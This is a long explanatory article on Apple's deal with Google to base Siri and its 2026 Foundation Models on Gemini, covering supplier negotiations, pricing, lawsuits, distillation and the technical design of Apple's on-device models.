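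The hardware is compatible with a wide range of model sizes. The Next Web says the Google servers use Nvidia's B200 chips. A standard Nvidia server has eight of these, with about 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, so a 1.2-trillion-parameter model would fit at 8 bits per parameter. A model of more than 2 trillion parameters would fit at 4 bits, and so would a much smaller one. Version 10 is still the only model with a reported size of 1.2 trillion parameters, and the public may never have used it, since Apple never released the Siri it was built for.

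## Why did Apple choose Google, and on what terms?

Apple seems to have chosen Google because of price. In November 2025 Gurman reported that a model from Anthropic had beaten Gemini in Apple's internal comparison, but that Google "made more sense financially", partly because the two companies already had a search agreement (quoted by Gruber). Two months later, Apple said publicly that Google had the most capable technology. Apple has not published test results that would show which company's model was better.

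### The comparison of 2025

OpenAI offered to train models for Apple in 2024, according to BGR's summary of a Bloomberg report, but Apple still thought its own models would be good enough.

Rockwell and Federighi then took over Siri because Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, had reportedly "lost confidence" in Giannandrea. By June 2025 Apple had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to train custom versions of their models, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025). The change of leadership probably made it easier to approach outside companies, since the new leaders had less reason than Giannandrea to defend the in-house models.

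Apple wanted to run the custom models on Private Cloud Compute rather than send requests to the AI company or a commercial cloud such as Amazon's, as customers usually do. After several rounds of testing, Apple concluded that Anthropic's technology suited Siri better than its own, and Adrian Perica, its head of corporate development, opened negotiations. The reports don't describe the tests, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's model was better at planning, summarizing or something else.

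The in-house option also weakened while Apple was evaluating it. Some members of the Foundation Models team felt Apple was scapegoating them for its slow progress, and others left. Competitors were reportedly offering researchers as much as $40 million a year, far more than Apple usually paid. The team behind MLX, Apple's open-source machine-learning software, nearly resigned together before Apple made counteroffers.

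Google was the last company to join the talks. According to 9to5Mac, Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Apple had recently approached Google and that Google had started training a model for Apple's servers. By then Apple and Anthropic had been far apart on price for at least two months.

| Supplier | Reported result in Apple's tests | Reported price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Behind Anthropic | None | Kept some functions in the plans for Siri |
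| OpenAI | None reported | None reported | Decided not to supply a custom model |
| Anthropic | First | Several billion dollars a year, rising steeply | No agreement for Siri |
| Google | Behind Anthropic | About $1 billion a year | Chosen |

Gurman said on a podcast in January 2026 that Anthropic was holding Apple "over a barrel". Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually for three years, according to MacRumors (2026). Assuming a first-year price of $3 billion, Apple would have paid $6 billion in the second year and $12 billion in the third. The total of $21 billion is seven times what Apple would pay Google over three years at the reported rate.

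Gurman's account doesn't include Anthropic's side, and people at Apple had a reason to make the price sound outrageous. Anthropic may have expected use of the new Siri to grow quickly and priced it accordingly. Apple kept using Anthropic's models despite the disagreement. Gurman said in the same interview that Apple "runs on Anthropic" internally, with custom versions of Claude on Apple's own servers for product development and internal tools.

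OpenAI's part is harder to establish. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that in autumn 2025 OpenAI took "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's custom model provider and to concentrate on building its own AI device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* points out that this doesn't show Apple ever offered OpenAI a contract. OpenAI may only have decided that it would refuse one. A company might also prefer this explanation to saying that it lost a contract to a competitor.

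Gurman said that until a few months before January, Apple was "not going to use Google". This is a little hard to reconcile with his own report that Google was already training a model for Apple in August. Perhaps Apple first approached Google to have an alternative to Anthropic, and only later came to prefer Google. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* similarly credits Apple with playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against each other.

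Google could also afford to ask for less because it would gain a foothold among roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, and possibly a share of revenue from purchases they make through the assistant, as Fortune (2026) suggested. Mudassir, a commentator quoted by Fortune, thought Google might also have been able to offer better guarantees on privacy and intellectual property because it owns its cloud. Both are guesses about the companies' motives, but they may explain why Google made the cheapest offer.

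### What the two companies announced

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next generation of Foundation Models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized Siri that year. In the text Google published, the companies commit only to Google supplying models and cloud technology for several years and Apple building at least one generation of its own models on them.

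Apple also promised to keep running Apple Intelligence on its devices and Private Cloud Compute, which later included servers in Google's data centers. The companies did not specify the price, the end date, which Gemini models the deal covered or what Apple could do with them. They also did not call the arrangement exclusive, and the phrase "help power" leaves room for other suppliers.

Apple will need some of that room. It will have to use other companies' models in countries such as China, according to AppleInsider.

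The statement's one reason for the choice was that, after "careful evaluation", Apple had determined that Google's technology provided "the most capable foundation" for its models. This appears to contradict the report that Anthropic's model came out ahead. Gruber's reading reduces the conflict. He thinks Anthropic and Google were both so far ahead of the existing Siri that the gap between them hardly mattered, so Apple could decide on financial grounds without settling for a poor model. "Foundation" may also cover more than a test score, such as whether the supplier has enough servers. The statement may simply have left out price, since companies announcing a partnership rarely say that they chose the cheaper partner.

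### What Apple pays

Bloomberg's figure of about $1 billion a year came from anonymous sources before the deal was signed. When the partnership became official, Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) could only repeat that figure.

In a second anonymous account, a person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times that it would be a cloud-computing contract under which Apple could pay "several billion dollars" over time. Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* quotes the passage, along with an estimate by Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management that the contract could be worth $5 billion to Google.

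These figures are consistent, since $1 billion a year for five years makes $5 billion. But "several billion" over an unstated period would fit many other prices too, and Munster may have based his figure on Bloomberg's.

The type of contract could matter more than the headline price. Under a licence, Apple would pay to use a model, perhaps at a fixed fee. Cloud customers usually pay for the computing they use, often with a minimum commitment. If Apple has a cloud contract of this kind, its bill would rise as people use Siri more, and $1 billion might be an early estimate or a minimum. In February 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google was Apple's preferred cloud provider, which is consistent with the Financial Times report but doesn't show how Apple pays.

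The reported price is small by Apple's standards. It comes to about 67 cents a year for each of 1.5 billion iPhone users, though many of them own phones too old for the new Siri. Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on Apple devices, so Apple would earn back the annual cost of Gemini in about 18 days.

### What happened to ChatGPT

Apple kept the ChatGPT link it had added to Siri in December 2024, and the link was still there in the June 2026 test version of iOS 27. Mendes (2026) showed in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that users of the new Siri app could hold down the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT in place of Siri. When the Google partnership became public, Munster had predicted that the link would "die on the vine", arguing that paying for two large models made little sense.

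OpenAI had hoped for much more from its partnership with Apple. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly thought the deal might bring in billions of dollars and eventually let OpenAI replace Google as Apple's search partner. By June 2026 OpenAI was exploring legal options against Apple, including a notice of breach of contract, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. Apple sued first, on a separate matter, accusing OpenAI on 10 July of stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*).

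In a September court filing, OpenAI described ChatGPT in Siri as "persistently underperforming", according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said the several steps needed to turn on the link discouraged users. It also blamed "minimal usage" of Apple Intelligence itself (TechRadar, *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*).

OpenAI had a reason to stress how badly the link had done. The filing is part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's AI company accuses Apple and OpenAI of using their partnership to stifle competition, and a link that few people use is less likely to have harmed anyone. But OpenAI probably didn't invent the complaint for this case, since it had been unhappy enough to consider suing Apple, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026).

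ChatGPT may also lose its position as the only outside chatbot in Siri. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to open Siri to competing assistants in iOS 27 (the story's opening is in Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026)). Apple built the system, called Extensions, but didn't present it in June. It would let users choose different companies' models for writing, images and open-ended chat, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*. On the day Apple released iOS 27, Lovejoy's *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI* (2026) reported signs in the code that users might eventually be able to replace Siri AI altogether with Claude or ChatGPT. Unreleased code is weak evidence of what Apple will offer, but Apple evidently did more than discuss the idea.

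### A cheap commodity or a dependence on a rival?

One view is that Apple made a good bargain because several companies can now supply an excellent model. A phone maker can buy one much as it buys memory chips, while keeping its devices, apps and customers, which are hard to copy. By buying a model, Apple avoids spending the hundreds of billions of dollars that its competitors are putting into data centers and training. The Financial Times called Apple a potential "kingmaker" for this reason, according to *Apple Avoids AI Infrastructure Arms Race With Multi-Billion Dollar Google Deal* (iClarified, 2026). *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri* (Nusca, 2026) makes the more modest argument that the partnership gives Apple time to improve its own AI.

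The opposite view is that Apple now relies on its main smartphone competitor for the most important part of its assistant. Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warned that this gives Google leverage. Google could raise the price when the contract ends, or keep its best models for its own Android phones.

Apple's 2025 search for a supplier counts against the view that AI models are a commodity. Apple considered three outside suppliers, but one reportedly asked for too much and another says it didn't want the job, which left Google. Buyers of a commodity usually have more sellers to choose from. Changing supplier later would also be expensive, because Apple would have to retune Siri's planner.

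Apple has ways to protect itself. It was still working on its own trillion-parameter model, and its right to modify Gemini and train smaller models from it may leave it with something useful if the partnership ends. Google also has a reason to keep Apple happy, because the two companies have a search agreement worth about 20 times as much per year as the Gemini deal. Apple still looks dependent on Google for the next few years. How long that lasts depends mostly on whether Apple's own large models catch up, since any other supplier would also know that Apple needed it.

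### Does the partnership give Google too much power?

Musk objected in January 2026 that the agreement would concentrate an unreasonable amount of power in Google, which already owns Android and Chrome. Saleem treated this as resentment in *Elon Musk Throws A Tantrum As Apple Steals The Icing*, and Musk's company does make a competing chatbot, but the objection has some force. Gemini already supplied AI features on Android and Samsung phones, so with Siri added, Google's models support the built-in assistants on most of the world's smartphones. A fault or bias in Gemini could then affect both iPhones and Android phones.

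One reply is that Apple trains and presents the assistant as its own product and doesn't let its partners train on users' data, so Google gains less than it would from putting its Gemini app on every iPhone. That answers the worry about data better than the worry that few companies can build such models. Another reply is that Apple lets users turn to a different chatbot, although ChatGPT was the only choice in the June test version.

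No court or regulator appears to have acted against the partnership itself. The closest ruling came in September 2025. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred the company from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, browser, assistant and Gemini app, but still allowed it to pay Apple for placement. The order covers how Google distributes its own products, so it may not apply to a contract in which Apple buys a model and offers the result under the Siri name.

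Musk filed his lawsuit over Apple's ChatGPT deal in August 2025, before Apple had settled on Google (Fortune, 2025). Apple asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it was "widely known" that Apple meant to work with other chatbots too (MacRumors, *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*, 2025). The Google agreement helps that defense by showing that OpenAI's partnership didn't keep a competitor out of Siri. The agreement does less for smaller AI companies, which would have to wait for Apple to open Extensions.

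## How much of the Apple Foundation Models comes from Gemini?

Apple used Gemini to train at least four of the five models it announced in June 2026. Its AI vice president, Subramanya, told journalists this on the day of the announcement. Apple has not disclosed whether any of the five also contains parameters that Google trained, which would affect how much Apple depends on Google. If Apple only trained its own models on Gemini's answers, it could probably keep using them after the partnership ended, but it would probably need Google's continued permission to run a modified copy of Gemini.

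### How one model learns from another

In distillation, engineers train one model, called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is to keep much of the teacher's ability in a model that is cheaper and faster to run.

The simplest method uses the teacher's written answers. Suppose engineers want a small student model to answer questions about a user's email. They invent thousands of inboxes with questions such as "When does Mom's flight land?", have the teacher answer them, and throw out the wrong answers. They then train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in ordinary post-training. They only need a way to send the teacher requests and permission to train on its replies. Permission can be harder to get, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers to build competing models this way.

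Engineers can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning. Before answering, the teacher might write that one email mentions a flight in 2019, that a newer one contains a booking for Friday, and that it should therefore look up the flight number from the newer email. The answer "4:40" alone wouldn't show the student which email mattered. This method requires the teacher's full reasoning, which companies that sell access to a model often hide or replace with a summary.

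The most detailed method copies the teacher's probabilities. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A written answer records only the tokens the model picked, while the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. The conversion is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. T is the "temperature", which is 1 by default. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The training software then tries to reduce the following loss, in which p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at the same temperature:

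L = T² × Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, suppose both models have a vocabulary of only three words and have to continue "Her flight lands at half past".

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% | 40% |
| five | 3 | 11.9% | 25.4% | 40% |
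| umbrella | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 20% |

At a temperature of 2, the sum is 0.690 × ln(0.690/0.40) + 0.254 × ln(0.254/0.40) + 0.057 × ln(0.057/0.20), which is about 0.19. Multiplying by T², which is 4, gives a loss of about 0.76. To reduce the loss, the software raises the student's score for "four" and lowers the other two scores.

If the student trained only on the written word "four", the targets for "five" and "umbrella" would both be zero, as if they were equally wrong. It learns from the probabilities that "five" is a sensible alternative and "umbrella" is not. The higher temperature gives these less likely words more weight in the loss. It also shrinks the adjustments to the student, and the factor T² compensates for that.

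To copy the teacher's probabilities, engineers have to run the teacher themselves or get its owner to record the probabilities for them. The two models also normally need the same vocabulary, because the software compares their probabilities token by token.

None of these methods copies the teacher's parameters, so the student can have a completely different design. But the student may still get much of its basic knowledge from the teacher, as well as its final refinements, because distillation can be used in pre-training. Google used it that way for Gemma 3, a family of small models that anyone can download.

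### Apple's reported rights over Gemini

The day after Apple and Google announced their partnership in January 2026, The Information reported that Apple could ask Google to change aspects of how Gemini worked. Apple could also fine-tune the model on its own, training it further so that it responds as Apple prefers. 9to5Mac's *Apple to fine-tune Gemini independently, no Google branding on Siri, more* (2026) quotes the report, which relied on a person involved in the project. Siri's answers carried no Google or Gemini branding in the prototype at the time.

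The same person said Apple expected the new Siri to state a country's population instead of listing links, and to reply at more length to a user who said they felt lonely. Fine-tuning can teach a model when and how to give such answers. But a Siri built this way would still run on Gemini, even if Apple gave the model another name, and most of the model's knowledge would come from Google's pre-training.

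In March, The Information reported that the agreement gave Apple much more freedom than that. According to a person with direct knowledge of the agreement, Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centers and could use it to produce smaller models, either for specific tasks or to run directly on Apple devices.

Gruber (2026) considers Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centers the best sign that Apple was doing more than relabeling Gemini. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Apple would want to run even a relabeled Gemini on its own servers to keep users' data away from Google.

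"Complete access" could also mean several things. If Apple has the files that contain Gemini's parameters, it can use all three kinds of distillation and could also start a new model from those parameters. If Google supplied Gemini as a program that Apple can run but not inspect, Apple might only be able to collect its answers and reasoning.

According to *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, MacRumors' summary of the March report, Apple has Gemini perform a series of tasks and explain its reasoning, then trains smaller models on the answers and explanations. MacRumors adds that the smaller models thereby learn Gemini's "internal computations". That claim is too strong, because a written explanation is more text from the model, and it can omit or misstate the calculation that produced the answer.

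MacRumors also relays that Apple had run into problems because Google had tuned Gemini for chatbots and coding, which didn't always suit Apple's needs, and that Apple's Foundation Models team was still working on models distinct from Gemini. So Apple seems to have had both Gemini-based models and its own models in development in the spring of 2026, and it's unclear from the report which of them became the AFM 3 family.

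### What Apple said in June 2026

*Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reports that at its June conference Apple presented models it had developed with Google using the technologies behind Gemini. In a research post about the same models, Apple called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google" but did not name Gemini.

According to the post, all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them for different designs and uses. Apple also greatly expanded its pre-training, using the latest generation of cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out.

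The chips are weak evidence of where the models came from. Apple trained its 2024 models on rented TPUs, well before it had an agreement about Gemini. Renting the chips doesn't give a customer access to the models Google trains on TPUs.

Subramanya was more specific at a talk for journalists after the keynote, where he discussed AFM 3 Core, AFM 3 Core Advanced, AFM 3 Cloud and the image model together. He said Apple had built them for its own chips, trained them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. "Frontier models" are a company's most capable ones. "Outputs" most naturally means written answers and, for the image model, pictures, though an engineer could also use it for probabilities.

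Subramanya said only that the quality of the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, was "similar to Gemini frontier models". That could describe a Gemini model, a model distilled from Gemini, or a model Apple trained without Google's help.

Federighi mostly talked about the finished product. "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," he said. According to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, he also said that Apple used none of the Gemini app's code on the iPhone and "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers", and that it didn't base Siri's knowledge on Google Search.

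Everything Federighi said would still be true if Apple used a version of Gemini that Google made for Apple alone. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) gives roughly this interpretation of his remarks, reporting that Apple relied on Google AI models, though different ones from those Google itself uses.

The name Gemini adds to the confusion because Google uses it for its models and often for its assistant as well (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Federighi ruled out the assistant entirely but the models only in part.

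A widely repeated quotation from Subramanya's talk, that the new models are "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", is probably a MacRumors writer's paraphrase. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* attributes the words to Subramanya, but in MacRumors' article they are outside the quotation marks, where the writer explains what Subramanya had said about four of the models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also extends the claim to all five.

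The misquotation matters most for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Subramanya's actual words don't rule out that Apple runs a modified Gemini there, so they are compatible with The Information's report in May that some Siri requests would go to a licensed version of Gemini. The misquotation seemed to contradict that report.

### Renamed Gemini, or Apple models taught by Gemini?

Apple and Google said in January that Apple's next models "will be based on" Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. Read literally, this means that Apple would adjust Gemini and give it an Apple name. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* described "version 10" this way, as a Gemini model specially modified for Apple's servers. That was probably accurate for the version of Siri planned for the spring.

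It fits most of the June models poorly. AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Cloud are successors to the device and server models described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that AFM 3 Core Advanced is based on a technique that Apple's researchers described in a paper submitted in January 2025. The earlier models and the technique came before the agreement with Google.

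However, a design only specifies how the parameters fit together. Engineers can take parameters from an existing model, cut some out or duplicate others, and continue training in a new design. Apple's own designs are therefore strong evidence that its models aren't simply Gemini under a new name, but they don't prove that Apple started from its own parameters.

AppleInsider argues nearly the opposite, that Gemini served only as a teacher and the result is "pure Apple technology and code". The claim about teaching agrees with what Subramanya said about four of the models. The rest goes further than Apple did, since Apple described the whole family as a collaboration with Google.

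If Apple used Gemini only to train its own models, "based on" is also a slightly odd description, because engineers don't usually say that a student model is based on its teacher. The phrase could still apply, particularly if Gemini's outputs made up much of the training material, and "cloud technology" would cover the TPUs. The companies were also describing a plan, and Apple had five months to change it.

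Apple may have done both. It could have built four models itself and used Gemini to teach them, but made AFM 3 Cloud Pro by training a Gemini model further. "Based on" would then be literally true of the largest model and loosely true of the others. This would use both of Apple's reported rights, to fine-tune Gemini and to distill it, and would explain why Subramanya compared only Cloud Pro with Gemini's best models.

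The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* comes close to this view. It calls the models Apple's own but says the new Siri's heaviest reasoning "reportedly" uses a large custom Google model. It doesn't name its source, so it may only be repeating the stories about the 1.2-trillion-parameter model.

This mixed account is open to two good objections. Subramanya may have left Cloud Pro out of his remark about distillation only because he was listing the models built for Apple's chips, and Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia's. Apple also said that *all* its models had a common foundation. If Cloud Pro were a modified Gemini and the others were not, it is hard to see what foundation it would share with a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone.

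Even so, the mixed account seems the most likely of the three. Subramanya's remark is good evidence that Apple taught the four smaller models with Gemini. The January wording and The Information's May report both suggest that Cloud Pro has a closer relationship to Gemini, and the only evidence against this is one vague phrase in Apple's post. But the case for Cloud Pro is much weaker than for the other four, because Apple has never described how it made that model.

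### Where the common foundation came from

The answer for the whole family may depend on what Apple meant by a "common initial foundation". The five models differ too much in size and design to have started from one unaltered set of parameters. Apple could have pre-trained its own single model and adapted it five ways, in which case Cloud Pro would be more Apple's work than the mixed account assumes. If Google supplied the starting model instead, even the model on a phone might contain parameters derived from Google's. Apple may also have meant something looser, such as shared training data, software and vocabulary.

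The best outside evidence concerns the vocabulary. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested AFM 3 Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro without opening any of its files, because Apple's license forbids reverse engineering. He used Apple's public commands to check, among other things, how the model counts text, and concluded that it has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0, both made by Google, use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

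One would expect a shared vocabulary if Apple had copied Gemini's probabilities or started from Google's parameters. But Gemma 3 and its tokenizer are free to download, so Apple could have adopted only the vocabulary. Simon found that two small safety models, which run alongside Core Advanced on the device, use a different, smaller vocabulary. This makes it a little more likely that Apple had a particular reason to use Google's vocabulary for the main model, such as distillation.

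There is no comparable evidence for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. On the day of the announcement, MacStories guessed that it was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and that AFM 3 Cloud was based on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A later version of the post does not include the guess. Apple has not named the Gemini models it used as teachers.

It is also not known how much of the training material Gemini produced. Apple's June post lists "synthetic data" among its sources but doesn't identify the models that generated it. Apple (2026) was no more specific in a summary of its training data dated 1 January, before the partnership became public. In June Apple promised a technical report for later that summer, but it doesn't seem to have published one. According to Simon, as of late October Apple had not even published Core Advanced's model card, the page where a developer normally explains what a model is.

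## How do the models that run on the device work?

Apple has two language models for its phones, tablets and computers. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and is small enough to stay in working memory. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, so the device keeps it in flash storage, alongside the user's photos and apps, and loads only a small part of it into memory for each request.

### AFM 3 Core and the model it replaced

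Apple describes AFM 3 Core as the next generation of its 3-billion-parameter dense model, but has published little about its internal design. The best guide is the 2025 version, which *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* covers in detail. Apple trained both generations to tolerate heavy rounding of their parameters, but it may have changed other parts of the design.

One of the 2025 techniques saves memory during long requests. To write each new token, the model needs information about all the earlier ones. Instead of recalculating this information, the software stores two sets of numbers for every token in every layer. The "keys" help the model find the earlier tokens that matter, and the "values" hold the information it takes from them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of the text.

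Apple divided the model's layers into two blocks. The first five-eighths of the layers produce keys and values as usual. The other three-eighths reuse the keys and values from the last layer of the first block, according to Apple's 2025 overview. If a 56-layer model stored 512 one-byte numbers per layer for each token, an email thread of 4,000 tokens would need about 115 MB of cache with every layer storing its own, or about 72 MB with only 35 layers doing so.

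The saving is 37.5%. The wait for the first word also falls by about that much, because the second block stores nothing about the prompt and the software can skip it while processing the prompt.

Apple also reduced most of the model's parameters to 2 bits each, so that 3 billion of them take up about 750 MB. The four permitted values were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale *s*:

s = f × max|W| / 1.5

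Here max|W| is the largest parameter in a group, ignoring its sign, and *f* is a factor that the training software can adjust. If the largest parameter is 0.45 and *f* is 1, then *s* is 0.3 and the permitted values are ±0.15 and ±0.45. The largest parameter stays the same, but one of 0.02 becomes 0.15. If *f* falls to two-thirds, the permitted values are ±0.1 and ±0.3, which suits small parameters better but cuts the largest by a third. Apple used training to find the best compromise for each group.

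During training, a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the software would measure no effect and stop improving the model. To avoid this, Apple ran the model with rounded parameters but calculated the adjustments as if the parameters had not been rounded. It then trained small add-ons, called adapters, to recover some of the quality still lost to rounding.

Apple's two accounts of the damage from compression conflict. In the overview, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rises slightly. In the technical report, it falls from 67.8 to 64.4, and the score on a test of following instructions falls from 85.1 to 82.3. The technical report is probably more reliable because it gives the scores before and after compression. A loss of about three points is still modest given that compression reduces the model to one-eighth of its size.

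Before compression, the 2025 model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Qwen-2.5-3B, a Chinese model of similar size, and about seven points lower than the newer and somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B. Apple recommended it for jobs such as summarizing text, picking out names and dates, and short dialogs. It said the model was not designed as a chatbot for general world knowledge. According to Simon, Apple's current developer guide also advises against using the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

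### Why the larger model can't change experts for every token

Simon found that AFM 3 Core Advanced is a 4.95 GB file on a Mac, or about 2 bits for each of its 20 billion parameters. It would fit in a phone with 12 GB of memory but take up two-fifths of that memory.

Leaving the experts in flash saves that space, but it would make an ordinary mixture of experts slow, because the model may use different experts for every token. Suppose each choice requires loading 1 GB of experts, which is 4 billion parameters at 2 bits each, and the flash storage delivers 3 GB per second. Each load would take a third of a second. A user would hardly notice that delay once at the start of an answer, but repeating it for every token would add 33 seconds to a 100-token answer.

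That example is pessimistic, since successive tokens often use some of the same experts and the phone can keep those in memory. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tested how much this helps on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, one of the phones that can run Core Advanced. The test used a version of the open model Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. For every token, the router picks eight of 256 experts in each of 40 layers. If none of them is already in memory, the phone must read about 566 MB.

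The phone generated only two to three tokens per second in short tests. In longer tests, a 512-token answer took around five minutes, and the program requested about 320 GB of expert data. With a 512 MiB cache that discarded the least recently used experts, the phone never found an expert it needed in the cache, because other layers' experts had always pushed it out first. With 576 MiB, it found 39% of them. Shams worked alone with a larger model than Apple's, and Apple's engineers could probably have made this approach faster. But they would have needed a very large improvement, because two or three tokens per second is too slow for a voice assistant.

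### How AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses its experts

When a request arrives, a small part of the model that always stays in memory processes the prompt and selects a set of "routed" experts for the whole prompt. The device copies these from flash and combines them with "shared" experts, which are active for every request. The result works like an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters. As the model writes the answer, it occasionally repeats the selection and replaces some of the routed experts.

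The shared experts make up a high percentage of the active parameters, so the device has less to load. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a lease and then for a birthday poem, the device might only replace the experts useful for legal language with those useful for verse. Knowledge of grammar would probably stay in memory.

The selector runs about every 32 tokens, according to Simon, so a 100-token answer would involve three more selections after the first. If each of them replaced a fifth of the 1 GB in the earlier example, the device would read 1.6 GB from flash in total. At 3 GB per second, that would take about half a second instead of 33 seconds.

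Apple also fixes the number of active parameters for each feature. Siri's new voices and dictation use 1 billion, and harder tasks can use more. When a request needs a larger version of the model, the device can add experts to those it has already loaded, so Apple doesn't have to store separate models of different sizes.

This design is less flexible than an ordinary mixture of experts, which could change experts at every word and number. If a user asks for a translation of a French invoice and a check of its total, the same experts may have to handle both the language and the arithmetic. Reselecting the experts frequently reduces this problem, but each reselection adds some loading time.

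### The research behind the design

Apple based Core Advanced on instruction-following pruning. Hou, Chen and colleagues developed the method at Apple and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and described it in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025). Pruning means removing the parts of a model that contribute least. Engineers normally do this once and ship the smaller model, but this method prunes the model separately for each prompt.

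Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts held more than 90% of the parameters in the paper's 9-billion-parameter model, so they offered the most to prune. In simplified form, a pruned feed-forward part calculates

F(X, m) = (σ(X W₁) ⊙ m) W₂

where X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are two tables of parameters, and σ is a simple function that lets the model learn more than straight-line relationships. The product X W₁ gives one number for each of thousands of "units". The mask *m* contains a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to drop, and ⊙ multiplies each unit by its entry in the mask. A dropped unit contributes nothing, so the device doesn't need the column of W₁ and the row of W₂ that belong to it. Keeping 6,656 of the 24,576 units in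 every layer reduced the 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion active parameters.

A separate model with 302 million parameters, called the predictor, creates the mask. The predictor processes the prompt, and a small network turns the predictor's internal state after the last token into a score for each unit in each layer, almost 1.4 million scores in all. The software keeps the units with the highest scores.

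Hou and colleagues trained the predictor and the main model together. As with rounding, a strict choice between 0 and 1 is hard to train because a small change in a score usually doesn't change the choice. So during training, they allowed the kept units to have values between 0 and 1. If a unit helped the model predict the next token, the software could raise that unit's score a little.

The first stage used ordinary text cut into chunks of equal length. The predictor chose units on the basis of one chunk, and the main model used them to predict the next:

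L = − Σ_k Σ_i ln p(x_i | earlier tokens, m_k)

Here m_k is the mask from chunk *k*, and the tokens x_i are those in chunk *k* + 1. The loss L falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. If one chunk begins a bread recipe, the next probably continues it, so the predictor learns which units are useful for recipes. In the second stage, the researchers used several million requests with good answers, and the predictor chose units from the request. When they skipped the first stage for a 6-billion-parameter model, it scored 50.9 instead of 61.3 on a test of school mathematics.

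They then compared the pruned 9-billion-parameter model with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter one and with the full 9-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Ordinary 3B model | 9B model pruned to 3B | Full 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| School mathematics | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
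| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The pruned model came close to the full one in coding, competition mathematics and planning. The planning result is encouraging for an assistant that has to work through apps. On open-ended requests, the pruned model kept much less of the full model's advantage. The comparison was fairly strict, because the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model had trained on 9 trillion tokens and the full model on 5 trillion.

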